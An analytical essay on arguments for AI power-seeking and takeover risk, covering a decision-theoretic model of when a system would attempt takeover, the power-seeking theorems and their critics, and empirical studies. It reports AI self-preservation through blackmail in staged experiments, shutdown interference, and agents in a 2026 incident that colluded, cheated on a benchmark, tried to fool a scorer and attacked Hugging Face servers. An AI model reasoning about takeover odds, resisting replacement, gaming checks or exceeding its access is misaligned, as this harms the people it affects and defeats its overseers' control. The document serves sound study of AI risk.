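| Starting case | More than 60% |
| Cooperation is worth 0.9 | More than 90% |
| Cooperation is worth 0.2 | More than 20% |
| Failure is worth −1 | More than 80% |
| Failure is worth 0.5 | More than 20% |
| Aversion to the means is 0.25 | More than 80% |
| Aversion to the means is 0.5 | No chance is high enough |

In the last row, even certain success would be worth only 0.5, less than the job is worth. Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, has the same structure.

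Several modest changes can do as much as one large one. If cooperation is worth 0.7, failure −0.5 and aversion to the means 0.1, the attempt is worthwhile only if it has about an 86% chance of success. Carlsmith thinks researchers have concentrated too much on the two extremes of building systems that people could trust with any amount of power and containing systems with the worst possible motives. Societies reduce crime by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong, and neither method has to be perfect.

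Carlsmith assumes that the system weighs outcomes by their probability and judges its own chances fairly well, and he admits that neither may be true. An overconfident system would make attempts that the inequality rules out, and more of its attempts would fail.

### Cheap attempts and expensive ones

The inequality explains the contrast in Carlsmith's 2021 report between crossing the street for a billion-dollar cheque and devoting one's life to founding a billion-dollar company, which would bring in the same amount of money. Somebody who crosses the street and finds that the cheque is fake has lost a minute, which leaves them almost exactly as well off as if they hadn't tried, so even a tiny chance of success makes the walk worthwhile.

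A founder who fails has lost years of her life. Suppose she values a billion dollars at 1 and her present life at 0.6, failure would leave her with 0.4, and the years of overwork would take 0.2 off the value of success. She should try only if her chance of success is above 50%, and hardly any founder has odds that good. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow made the same point in 2023, in a passage that a commenter quotes under Carlsmith's 2024 essay. A billion dollars would help Gallow pursue his ends, but he would rather have the time it would take to earn it, even before considering the chance of failure.

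The same reasoning can explain why a system would seek a little power and stop there. Carlsmith says that his framework also covers lesser acts, such as interfering with a shutdown or acquiring resources without permission. Suppose a system values its ordinary work at 0.6 and would value it at 0.65 with some extra, unauthorised computing time. If engineers catch it, they will restrict its access, an outcome it values at 0.55. Taking the computing time is worthwhile if the system has a better than even chance of getting away with it. Taking over the world might be worth 1, but if failure means deletion, worth 0, the system needs a chance of success above 60%. A system that rated its chances at 90% for the theft and 5% for the takeover would take the computing time but not attempt the takeover.

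Frequent small thefts are therefore weak evidence about takeover unless we also know what the system expected to happen if it was caught. They may still matter, because a system that has accumulated resources has a better chance in any later attempt. Carlsmith notes that a takeover could begin with a system that wants only slightly more freedom or better odds of survival, though he expects that systems would aim at takeover directly at some point.

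Severe penalties meant to prevent small thefts can backfire. If engineers delete any system that they catch stealing computing time, a system that knows they are about to catch it gains nothing by cooperating, so an attempt at something much worse is worthwhile even if it is unlikely to succeed. Carlsmith urges great caution about making failure worse for AI systems, for both ethical and practical reasons.

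### Why the classic argument needs takeover to be easy

Carlsmith uses the framework to reconstruct what he calls the classic argument, which he finds in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and in much of Yudkowsky's writing. Roughly, the argument is that people will build systems that meet the agency and motivation conditions, and some of these will be able to take over the world very easily, with a very high chance of success and by a very wide variety of methods. Most such systems would see at least some benefit in having taken over. Since they would find a method compatible with their inhibitions and wouldn't have to worry about failing, they would choose to take over.

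If takeover is easy, most of the inequality drops out. When p is almost 1, the value of failure hardly matters. If there are many routes to takeover, the system can probably find one that involves nothing it has learned to avoid, so I is close to zero. For instance, a system with a firm rule against lying might find a way to mislead people that it doesn't consider lying. The inequality then depends on whether S is even slightly greater than C. In this case, Carlsmith writes, "only very weak forms" of instrumental convergence are needed.

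Ease and variety matter for different reasons, and a reader can accept one without the other. If a system's only good route to power were very likely to succeed but involved killing people, a strong aversion to killing could still stop it. Carlsmith expects that ease and variety will usually go together, because if a plan is likely to work despite many possible obstacles, there are probably several ways around them.

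When takeover is harder, the system needs a stronger motive. The table shows the highest value the system can place on cooperation and still find an attempt worthwhile, assuming success is worth 1 and the system has no aversion to the means.

| Chance of success | If failure is worth 0 | If failure is worth −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Below 0.99 | Below 0.98 |
| 90% | Below 0.90 | Below 0.80 |
| 60% | Below 0.60 | Below 0.20 |
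| 30% | Below 0.30 | Below −0.40 |

If an attempt to take over has a 99% chance of success, nearly any system that would prefer to be in charge has reason to try. If the chance is 30% and failure would be bad for the system, only one that found cooperation actually bad, rather than just less good than being in charge, would try.

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, reached a similar conclusion about AI systems that could plausibly, but not confidently, threaten humanity. A lower chance of success makes such systems less dangerous in two ways, since they are less likely to win a conflict and have less motive to enter one. He proposed that the key factor is how much the system expects to gain from cooperation compared with conflict.

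Carlsmith suspects that many people dismiss the danger of takeover because they doubt that any system will become this capable, and that they would worry much more if they thought one would. He finds it "disturbingly plausible", though far from obvious, that the first superintelligent system could take over this easily if progress were extremely fast. For systems that could not, he knows of no "very clean argument" that they would seek power in dangerous ways. He sees instead a list of difficulties that becomes more worrying as takeover gets easier.

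### Goals that give no reason to gamble

Bostrom imagined an AI system with the goal of making at least one paperclip. It takes over the world to check again and again that the paperclip exists, and to make some spares. Carlsmith thinks the silliness of the example shows that Bostrom imagined takeover as having almost no downside for the system. Takeover would be much less appealing if the attempt carried even a 1% risk that people would shut the system down and destroy its paperclip.

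Suppose a system wants only to make one paperclip and is already 99.99% sure that it has. Cooperation is then worth 0.9999 and a takeover that succeeds 99% of the time is worth 0.99, so the system should cooperate. Now suppose a system wants as many paperclips as possible and values each one equally. If cooperation would bring it a thousandth of the paperclips it could make with the whole world's resources, attempting a takeover is worthwhile at any chance of success above 0.1%.

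An argument that assumes takeover will be difficult therefore has to show that training would produce something closer to the second kind of system, not only that most possible goals would benefit from more power. Carlsmith credits Garfinkel with a comparison to car parts. Most arrangements of a car's parts would not work, but that is no reason to expect a particular car to break down, because engineers chose its arrangement. Carlsmith thinks evidence will have to settle whether developers can choose an AI system's motives as successfully.

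A system may also want several things. Carlsmith imagines somebody who cares about making one paperclip and about spending the next week with his family. Taking over the world would require a month of hacking and construction work. He could easily prefer to stay at home and be slightly less sure that the paperclip gets made. A defender can answer that a powerful enough system could have both, but this assumes even greater capabilities.

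Short-term goals weaken the motive for takeover in another way. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a system that at each step collects a reward and faces a fixed chance that people will shut it down. The system can accept a one-time loss to take over and remove that threat. Takeover always succeeds in the model, but a sufficiently short-sighted system still has no reason to attempt it.

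For example, suppose the system earns one point a day, faces a 1% chance of shutdown each day, and would have to give up 50 points to take over and end that risk. If it cares only about the next 30 days, it expects about 26 points from cooperating and a loss of 20 from a takeover. If it cares about a whole year, it expects about 97 points from cooperating and 315 from a takeover. The two options are equally good if it cares about roughly the next 120 days.

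The threat of shutdown is part of the system's motive for a takeover. If the daily chance of shutdown fell from 1% to 0.05%, cooperating for a year would be worth about 334 points, more than the takeover would be. Shutting systems down readily can deter a takeover attempt by making it more likely to fail, but it also makes cooperation worth less to a system that wants to keep running. The model includes only the second effect, because no takeover in it can fail.

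Matthew Barnett, a critic of arguments for AI takeover, objects that the classic argument leaves out an AI system's best alternative, which is to sell its work, accumulate property lawfully and buy what it wants, such as an enormous number of paperclips. He argues that even agents with very different values usually do better by trading, because war destroys resources and the losing side may lose everything. He adds that an easy takeover might still not be worthwhile, since growing wealth may make compromise more attractive even as takeover becomes easier.

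In terms of the inequality, Barnett argues that C will be high. That depends partly on people, because a system that cannot own or bargain for anything has less to lose. Another commenter expects a powerful misaligned system to put the value of cooperation very close to zero, because its values would barely overlap with ours. The commenter also thinks that even if people made cooperation attractive, the system would choose plans that looked harmless while steadily improving its own position. If that is right, C is unlikely to stay above the value of an attempt for long. Barnett and the commenter disagree about the system's goals and what people could credibly offer it, and the usefulness of power doesn't settle either question.

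### Other AI systems that would resist or join in

Barnett also doubts that a single system will ever be strong enough to overthrow existing institutions, because many other AI systems would have reason to oppose it. Their resistance would make an attempt less likely to succeed and require more resources. Carlsmith agrees that the first superintelligent system would arrive in a world different from today's, because people would probably already be using somewhat weaker systems to strengthen their defences.

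Several systems could instead act together against people, but they would have to share what they gained. Suppose a system values cooperation with people at 0.2, sole control of the world at 1, and failure at 0. It should try to take control alone if its chance of success is above 20%. If it has to divide the world equally with two others, and values a third of the world a third as much as the whole, the joint attempt must have more than a 60% chance of success. This makes coordination unattractive unless three systems together are far more likely to succeed than one. They might be, particularly if people rely on the other two for monitoring.

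Copies of one model that shared a goal would not need to divide their gains among themselves. But Carlsmith points out that if each copy wanted power for itself, they would be like clones of a selfish psychopath, with good reason to distrust each other.

Carlsmith is more hopeful about preventing any single system from gaining an overwhelming advantage than about avoiding dependence on AI systems as a group. The systems that restrain one powerful AI might choose to stop. They could do so together or separately, and if they acted separately they wouldn't need to divide any gains or trust each other. However, they would all have to turn against people within a fairly short time, before anybody could correct the first failures. Whether rival systems would protect people therefore depends partly on whether they would also find an attempt worthwhile once the first one had begun.

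### Writing the assumption beside the premise

A probability for Disempowerment is hard to interpret unless its author says how easy she thinks takeover would be and how strongly systems would want it. She should state whether one system would have to act alone, how likely it would think success was, what would happen to it if it failed, and how much it could get without attempting takeover. For example, suppose a system would have to act alone, would be deleted if it failed, and could get about half of what it wants by cooperating. It would then attempt takeover only if it expected to succeed more than half the time.

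She is unlikely to be sure how easy takeover would be, so she can consider several cases. The figures below are invented and are conditional on the earlier premises being true, including the premise that power-seeking systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage.

| How easy takeover is | Probability of this case | Chance that a system tries | Chance that the attempt succeeds | Contribution to risk |
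|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20% | 70% | 95% | 13.3% |
| Uncertain | 30% | 20% | 50% | 3.0% |
| Hard | 50% | 3% | 5% | 0.1% |

Her total is about 16%, and four-fifths of it comes from the case in which takeover is easy. Suppose she is then persuaded that powerful systems will face strong rivals, so she lowers the probability of the easy case from 20% to 5% and adds the difference to the hard case. Her total falls to about 6%. To get back to 16% without changing her mind about rivals, she would have to believe that a system would attempt takeover about 86% of the time in the uncertain case, instead of 20%.

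Instrumental convergence enters in the column for whether a system tries, and theory gives little help with the lower rows. Tarsney, whose main result concerns power that is close to absolute, writes that it would be most interesting to calculate how often a random agent would seek power when its chances were limited and failure would leave it much worse off. He thinks the difficulty is justifying assumptions about the agent's goals and the risks it would have to run. He also leaves open that agents may be averse to seeking power, which would make them unlikely to do it even where the rest of the inequality favoured an attempt.

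## What the power-seeking theorems allow one to conclude

Some people give the power-seeking claim a high probability because they believe researchers have proved it. They usually have in mind the theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which show that in many environments where an agent can be shut down, "most reward functions make it optimal to seek power". "Most" here refers to reward functions, so it does not by itself imply a probability above 50% for High-Impact Failures. A small example shows what the word covers.

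### Two rooms and an off switch

Turner and colleagues use a world with eight states. The agent starts in a hall, where it must enter the left-hand room, enter the right-hand room or shut down, and it can never return to the hall. Each room has an entrance and two other places. Suppose the right-hand room contains a desk and a bed, and the agent can stay at either or move between them. The left-hand room contains a chair and a window. The agent can stay in the chair indefinitely, but after one step at the window it must go back to the chair. If it shuts down, it stays shut down.

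A reward function gives every state a number, which the agent collects for each step it spends there. A discount rate between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. At 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% of its value, and one two steps away for 81%. An optimal policy is a way of behaving that collects the highest possible discounted total. Turner and colleagues use optimal policies to represent highly intelligent agents.

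They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure it at a given state, they take a range of possible reward functions and calculate how well an optimal agent would do on average:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the state, γ is the discount rate, V* is the highest discounted total reward the agent can get from s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward the agent cannot control because it is already in s. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

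Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. This doesn't assume that the agent likes power. An agent that has shut down gets only that state's reward, which averages 1/2, so its power is 1/2. An agent at the desk has power 2/3, because it can choose whichever of the desk and the bed has the higher reward, and the larger of two random numbers averages 2/3. A very patient agent at the chair has power of about 0.58, because it can be at the window only every other step.

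The ranking depends on which rewards are possible. If the agent were certain to earn rewards only for being shut down, the shutdown state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore take any reward function and rearrange its numbers among the states in every possible way. They count the rearrangements under which each of two actions is better, and say that an action is better under "most" reward functions if its count is at least as high as the other's.

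For example, suppose a very patient agent cares only about where it spends its time in the long run. The rewards 10, 7, 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the desk, the bed, the chair, the window and the shutdown state in 120 ways. Going right is best in 60 of them, going left in 30 and shutting down in 30, so going to one of the two rooms is best three times as often as shutting down.

Turner and colleagues prove two general results. If every option available in one state has a counterpart in another, the second state gives the agent at least as much power under most rearrangements of the rewards. And if two actions lead to separate regions, one of which contains a copy of the other, it is optimal under most rearrangements to enter the larger region. Exact copies are rare in realistic environments, but agents that maximise their long-run average reward need less symmetry. Such agents tend not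 to settle in any particular state, so they tend to avoid shutdown, which they could never leave. In Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost ends the game, while a surviving player has thousands of ways to go on. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, including many that have nothing to do with the game's score.

More power is not always the better choice, even for these agents. In one of their examples, a detour gives access to three final destinations and a direct route to only two of them. The detour gives more power (3/4 against 2/3), but it is the best choice for only a third of random reward functions. Only one destination requires the detour, and an agent that prefers either of the other two does better to take the direct route.

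The proofs cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal, that designers usually try to specify good rewards, and that their results do not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) later relaxed the assumption of optimality, requiring only that a decision-maker be "retargetable", which means roughly that changing a setting, such as its reward function, can redirect it towards other outcomes. The prediction in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) still covers learned policies only "insofar as" they optimise the rewards that trained them.

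### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad does not dispute the proofs, but his complaint about premise shifting is that a result about avoiding shutdown enters the argument at the wrong point. The result helps explain why people could not just switch off a system that was already trying to disempower humanity, but it gives no reason to think a system would try. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they have not proved it, and they write that they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers others. In their sense, a system gains power whenever it becomes better placed to reach its goals, so a system that wanted to save the whales would seek power too.

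A preference for having more options might fill the gap, since a system that owned everything would have more options than one that owned a little. Thorstad replies that getting rid of people could also remove options, for instance by leaving the system fewer agents to interact with. An agent could also value its options, as people do, without being willing to cause a catastrophe to keep them. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which can seek power without obliterating their competitors because they may place at least modest value on the welfare of people elsewhere.

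Thorstad's next objection replaces the shutdown state with what he calls Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. Everything that happens there is harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of each room, so the theorem implies that going there is optimal for most reward functions. If Dreamland has twenty states and the two rooms have four between them, for example, the highest reward will be in Dreamland five times in six.

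A defender could accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then the danger is easy to remedy. She could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would value all the ways of counting sheep about equally because they are so similar. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to this reply. But if the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent wants in Dreamland, it is also a poor guide to whether the agent would accept shutdown. The objection does not show that real systems would let people switch them off. A system that wanted something in the outside world would avoid both Dreamland and shutdown, but this argument relies on an assumption about what the system wants rather than on the number of states.

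Thorstad also objects to the rearrangements themselves, because an agent acts on the values it actually has. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. He would rob her if the two values were swapped, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, the arrangements that favour a crime go from one of two to 18 of 24, but learning that more crimes are possible is no reason to think Thorstad more dangerous.

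He thinks a capable system with reasonably good training would be similar, because its values would not be drawn at random. This is plausible, but the comparison with people favours his side, because parents and schools have raised billions of people and we know roughly how many of them rob old ladies. We have no such record for systems more capable than any that exist, and Turner and colleagues suspect it may be hard to specify rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

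### Counting only the goals that fit the training

An earlier paper, Krakovna and Kramar's *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), partly answers this objection. It counts only the goals compatible with an agent's training, meaning those for which the trained agent acts optimally in every situation it met in training. The paper illustrates this with the video game CoinRun. Researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that always lay at the end of the level, so the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end fitted its training equally well. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

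Suppose a trained agent is in a situation unlike any in its training, and one of its options is to shut down. The rewards for places it has never visited did not affect its training, so swapping them turns one goal compatible with that training into another. If a compatible goal makes shutdown the best choice, the reward for shutting down must be higher than the reward at any place the agent could keep returning to, because the agent can collect the shutdown reward only once. When that reward is swapped with the reward at one of those places, the agent will prefer to go there and collect the higher reward repeatedly. With n such places, every compatible goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour avoiding it, so at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, or 90% if there are nine places.

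The agent also has to be patient enough for repeated later rewards to be worth more than one immediate reward. If it needs ten extra steps to reach a place where it can stay, staying there is worth about 3.5 times as much as one immediate reward at a discount rate of 0.9, but only about half as much at 0.8.

Krakovna and Kramar make several simplifying assumptions, including that the agent learns a goal, that training picks this goal at random from the compatible ones, that no reward is negative, and that the agent cannot get from the new situation to any state it knew in training. If rewards could be negative, an agent that disliked every other option might choose to shut down. If its training had included similar choices about shutdown, the developers would have had a chance to influence what it did. Thorstad's objection applies to the assumption that training picks the goal at random.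 CoinRun is also a reason to doubt that assumption, because the researchers could not have found out by counting goals which one their agent had learned.

### When more power predicts a choice

Tarsney's version of the whole argument for AI risk starts from a default tendency to seek power. He doesn't assume that rewards build up from state to state. He considers any agent that maximises expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The agent's preferences are random only in the sense that we have no reason to expect it to prefer one outcome to another, any set of preferences is possible, and it is not indifferent to everything. One option gives more power than another if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes.

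Tarsney distinguishes three strengths of instrumental convergence. In a choice between two options, a random agent is at least as likely to take the one with more power as the other under weak convergence, more likely to take it under strict convergence, and certain to take it under absolute convergence.

If one option keeps every lottery the other offers and adds some, convergence is strict, because the agent gives up nothing and may gain. If an option widens the range of available lotteries in every direction, as extra money might if it improved the agent's chances of success at anything, convergence is absolute, and the agent would even accept a small risk to get the more powerful option.

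Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither condition holds. Tarsney then relabels the outcomes, much as Turner and colleagues do, to compare a menu of fish and lamb with a menu of soup. If the wider range contains a relabelled copy of the narrower one, he can guarantee weak convergence. If the copy fits inside without touching the wider range's boundary, he can guarantee strict convergence. But strict convergence requires only a probability above one half, so 50.1% would be enough.

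He also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one random agents will choose. Imagine a prize draw with ten prizes. One option lets the agent remove any prize, which leaves the other nine equally likely. The other lets it make one prize three times as likely as each of the rest. An agent that would like anything except the socks should remove the socks, because it is then sure to get something it likes, compared with a 92% chance under the other option. An agent that wants only the bicycle should make the bicycle more likely, which gives it a 25% chance instead of 11%. So we can't tell which option gives more power without knowing something about the agent.

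Power-seeking is easier to predict in agents that could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. No position could be better for an expected utility maximiser, whatever it wants. Because expected utility changes smoothly with the available lotteries, nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney expects it to tempt most such agents unless their prospects without it are already very good or seeking it has serious downsides. This fits Carlsmith's view that the classic argument is cleanest when takeover is easy, although an agent that could bring about any outcome might still choose one that was good for people.

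### Random desires without a taste for resources

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* reaches a more sceptical conclusion from a similar starting point. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia. If all she wants is to fetch you a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would only delay the milk. It is harder to say what she would probably do if we knew nothing about her desires, which Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, are a random sample of all possible desires.

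Gallow proves that an agent with randomly chosen desires, facing a one-off choice between two acts, is equally likely to prefer either. For example, she would be as likely to seize a power station as to leave it alone if no further choices followed. With three or more options, she is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. In one illustration with three acts, her chances of choosing them are about 38%, 33% and 29%. An act with a certain result may be wonderful or terrible by her standards, whereas the value of an act with many possible results tends to average out, so the predictable act is more often the best of the three, and also more often the worst.

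Gallow finds that the agent has two more biases, towards keeping its desires as they are and towards acts that give it more choices later. He finds none towards survival, resources, technology or a better mind. Improving its own mind may even leave more to chance, since the agent can't foresee what it would choose afterwards. The bias towards keeping its desires is disputed, and *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

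The even odds are consistent with Turner and colleagues' result because the two cases differ in whether the agent gets to choose again. If going right led to one fixed result, a random agent would be as likely to prefer shutting down as going right. If it leads to a further choice between the desk and the bed, the best of the three places is on the right two times in three. The bias Gallow finds towards having more choices later reflects the same effect. He denies that it amounts to a bias towards power in any ordinary sense, though the two may coincide in particular decisions.

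His results don't make random desires safe. He also proves that in a realistic choice among three acts, Sia has at least a 25% chance of choosing any given act, and among four, at least a 12.5% chance. If one of three acts were an attack on humanity, a 25% chance of it would be alarming, but the danger would come almost entirely from the randomness of her desires and very little from the usefulness of power.

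### From a share of goals to a probability

The results support different readings of the power-seeking claim, and each one depends on an assumption about where goals come from.

| Source | What the result covers | Reading it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | Optimal agents keep options open and avoid shutdown under most rearrangements of their rewards. | Usefulness; pursuit only if all rearrangements are equally likely |
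| Krakovna and Kramar | Trained agents avoid shutdown in a situation unlike their training. | Pursuit of survival, if training picks compatible goals at random |
| Tarsney | Random agents tend to choose wider ranges of outcomes where a ranking exists. | Pursuit; close to catastrophic pursuit where near-absolute power is cheap to get |
| Gallow | Random agents favour predictable acts, stable desires and later choices. | A weak form of pursuit that does not extend to resources or survival |

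Suppose a reader gives High-Impact Failures a probability of 90% based on the example with nine places. That 90% is a share of goals, so she would also need to know how likely training is to produce each one. If training were fifty times as likely to produce each goal that accepts shutdown as each goal that avoids it, the agent would have about a 15% chance of avoiding shutdown. If training were instead five times as likely to produce each goal that avoids shutdown, the chance would be about 98%, and the theorem would be true in both cases. Tarsney likewise gives probabilities only where convergence is absolute, because any other figure would need precise assumptions about the distribution of the agent's goals.

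Even a reliable probability that an agent avoids shutdown would describe only one choice by one agent. The High-Impact Failures premise also depends on how many systems companies deploy, how often those systems face such choices, whether people stop them, and whether the damage exceeds a trillion dollars. A system that delayed its shutdown by an hour to finish a spreadsheet would behave as the theorem predicts and do no damage.

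A reader who has already raised her credence in Alignment Difficulty because of the theorems should not raise her credence in High-Impact Failures for the same reason. But the theorems do give her grounds not to set her credence in the pursuit reading close to zero, at least for very capable systems in situations their training did not cover. How high it should be depends on which goals training produces, and she can learn that only by studying trained systems.

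## What current AI systems have been observed to do

AI systems have already taken access that nobody gave them, both in staged experiments and, in the summer of 2026, on other people's computers. To use this evidence, a forecaster needs to know what goal people had given the system, what stood in its way, and whether the developer's usual safeguards were running. The behavior of an agent with an impossible task and no filters is weak evidence of how an office assistant will behave.

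She should also distinguish cases where a system gained access or resources for a task from cases where it kept power that people wanted back, because the Disempowerment premise is true only if systems keep the power they take.

### When a model faces replacement

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the best-known staged experiments on what it called "agentic misalignment". Its researchers gave 16 models freedom to act on their own, then put an obstacle in the way of their goals, such as a plan to replace them. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints parts of Anthropic's account. In one scenario, a Claude model tried to blackmail an executive by threatening to tell his wife and superiors about his affair. Models from every major provider tested showed at least some willingness to do harm, including corporate espionage and,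 in extreme scenarios, actions that could have led to a death.

Anthropic attributed the blackmail to deliberate strategic reasoning rather than confusion, and at the time it knew of no such case in real use. Blackmailing someone to avoid being replaced is a clear attempt to keep power against human wishes, so these experiments bear directly on Disempowerment. However, the researchers chose the model's goal, the threat of replacement and the secret it could use as blackmail. The results show what models may do in such a situation, but not how often deployed systems would face one.

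Other researchers have tested whether a model will interfere with an attempt to shut it down. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), a paper that measures how often AI agents choose behaviour of this kind, rates the realism of these shutdown experiments as low to medium and that of Anthropic's experiments as medium to high. It also describes the shutdown results as highly sensitive to prompt wording and confounded, meaning that something other than the tendency under study could explain them.

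A model that keeps working after a shutdown notice may be defying the notice, or it may have thought its task mattered more. Unless the researchers made clear which instruction took priority, we can't tell these explanations apart. Related experiments on whether a model will protect another model from shutdown get a medium rating for realism, and the researchers who ran them also put the model under stress.

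### Low rates in ordinary tasks

Models seem to seek power much less often when nobody pushes them towards it. *SysAdmin* (2026), a benchmark for power-seeking in leading models, used a second AI model as a judge, which flagged power-seeking in 1.82% of tasks, averaged over all models and conditions. The judge tended to flag too many cases in the main experiment. Correcting for its mistakes left forty cases and lowered the rate in every run. To confirm that the method could detect power-seeking, the researchers also gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, tasks that explicitly asked for it.

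The 1.82% is a share of tasks, not of models, and forty cases are few to divide among several models and conditions.

*Instrumental Choices* describes an earlier study with a similar result. Its researchers put agents in realistic scenarios that gave them opportunities to preserve themselves, acquire resources and protect their goals. The agents rarely took these opportunities, but the rates were very sensitive to short passages in the prompt that encouraged them to act on their own initiative. This is a reason to distrust high rates from heavily worded prompts, and also not to rely too much on the low ones, since a business that wants a proactive agent may put similar encouragement in its instructions.

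### What models write

Some tests score a model's answers instead of its actions. InstrumentalEval has 76 written tasks that cover evading shutdown, hacking, running copies of oneself, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned and deceiving people. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 1, and any answer that scores 0.5 or above counts as showing instrumental reasoning.

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used this benchmark to follow one small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through the later stages of its training. The model learned first from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally from reinforcement learning in which a program could check whether each answer was right, as in mathematics or coding. Theory gives some reason to expect instrumental behaviour to appear in this last stage, because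 it is the first that directly rewards the model for achieving something.

After the first stage, 19 of the 76 answers (25.0%) showed instrumental reasoning. The number rose to 35 (46.1%) early in the reinforcement learning and then fell to nine (11.8%) in the finished model. Compared with the first stage, the finished model no longer showed instrumental reasoning on 13 tasks and newly showed it on three. A larger model in the same family also ended lower than it began, at 22.4% compared with 35.5%. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that this kind of training may narrow a model's behaviour around the answers that earn rewards and create little open-ended pressure to seek power.

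The exact percentages are not very reliable. When a second judge model scored the same answers, the two agreed on 69% of them on average, and on only 55% at the peak, hardly better than a coin toss. Some of the prompts also describe the behaviour in openly harmful language, though Alparslan and colleagues found that this and other features of the framing explained only about 15% of the variation in scores. The decline is better established than the levels, but it was observed in a small model answering written questions, and agents that work for days with tools may behave very differently.

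Models are also easily prompted to write about survival. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) reports that longer prompts increased the language of self-preservation in 10 of 12 models, while tightly constrained prompts suppressed it in most. The paper attributes this to how much people have written about pleading for their lives, which a model tends to reproduce when it continues a long conversation on the subject. This counts against treating a model's pleas as evidence that it would act to survive.

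### How good the staged evidence is

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. They looked at eight properties that could help a system escape human control, and assessed whether each study measured what it claimed to, covered the whole property, and had a result that would hold outside the laboratory.

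They judged the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", which in their scheme describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. They gave the same rating to self-preservation and to strategic deception, which had the most studies. The two studies of whether models can copy themselves without help had conflicting results. For situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances), the evidence was slightly negative on balance.

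No study did well on whether its result would hold in real use. Uuk and colleagues doubt that this can be fixed for the most dangerous properties, because no responsible researcher would let a system attempt a real takeover. They also chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking positive results. This should have made the evidence look stronger than it is, but they still found it weak.

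### The attack on Hugging Face

The incidents of summer 2026 took place on real computers, which partly answers this complaint. The largest was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They had about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, including the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked.

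OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The instructions prohibited any other route, and OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. According to the benchmark's designers, perhaps 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. The agents that misbehaved had usually been given one of these impossible tasks.

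Roughly 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for each other, and between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. About 95% were copies of a research model that OpenAI called "highly persistent" and did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. For the evaluation, OpenAI had deliberately switched off Sol's cyber classifiers, which block dangerous hacking requests.

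The agents had a surprisingly narrow motive, which was to avoid failing a test for cheating. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), within four hours they had a cheat that worked on every task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automatic scorer would examine the record of each run and fail any agent that had cheated. They set out to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and they hoped to find clues on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI was not running that check, so they could have passed by handing in the answers they already had.

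METR had AI analysts classify the reasons for joining of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each. The analysts classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or other agents' records, 66 as showing a broader interest in shared infrastructure or login credentials, and 44 as exploring opportunistically. Only 21 mentioned helping their peers or strengthening the group. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely. It also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for much of its analysis, and could not rule out that the model had misled it.

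The agents' interest in infrastructure is the finding that most suggests instrumental convergence, because credentials are useful for many purposes and some agents collected them without knowing clearly how they would help. One of the agents coordinating the attack joined mainly because it hoped to find something to share. But almost all of this activity served one final aim, getting a passing score on a test.

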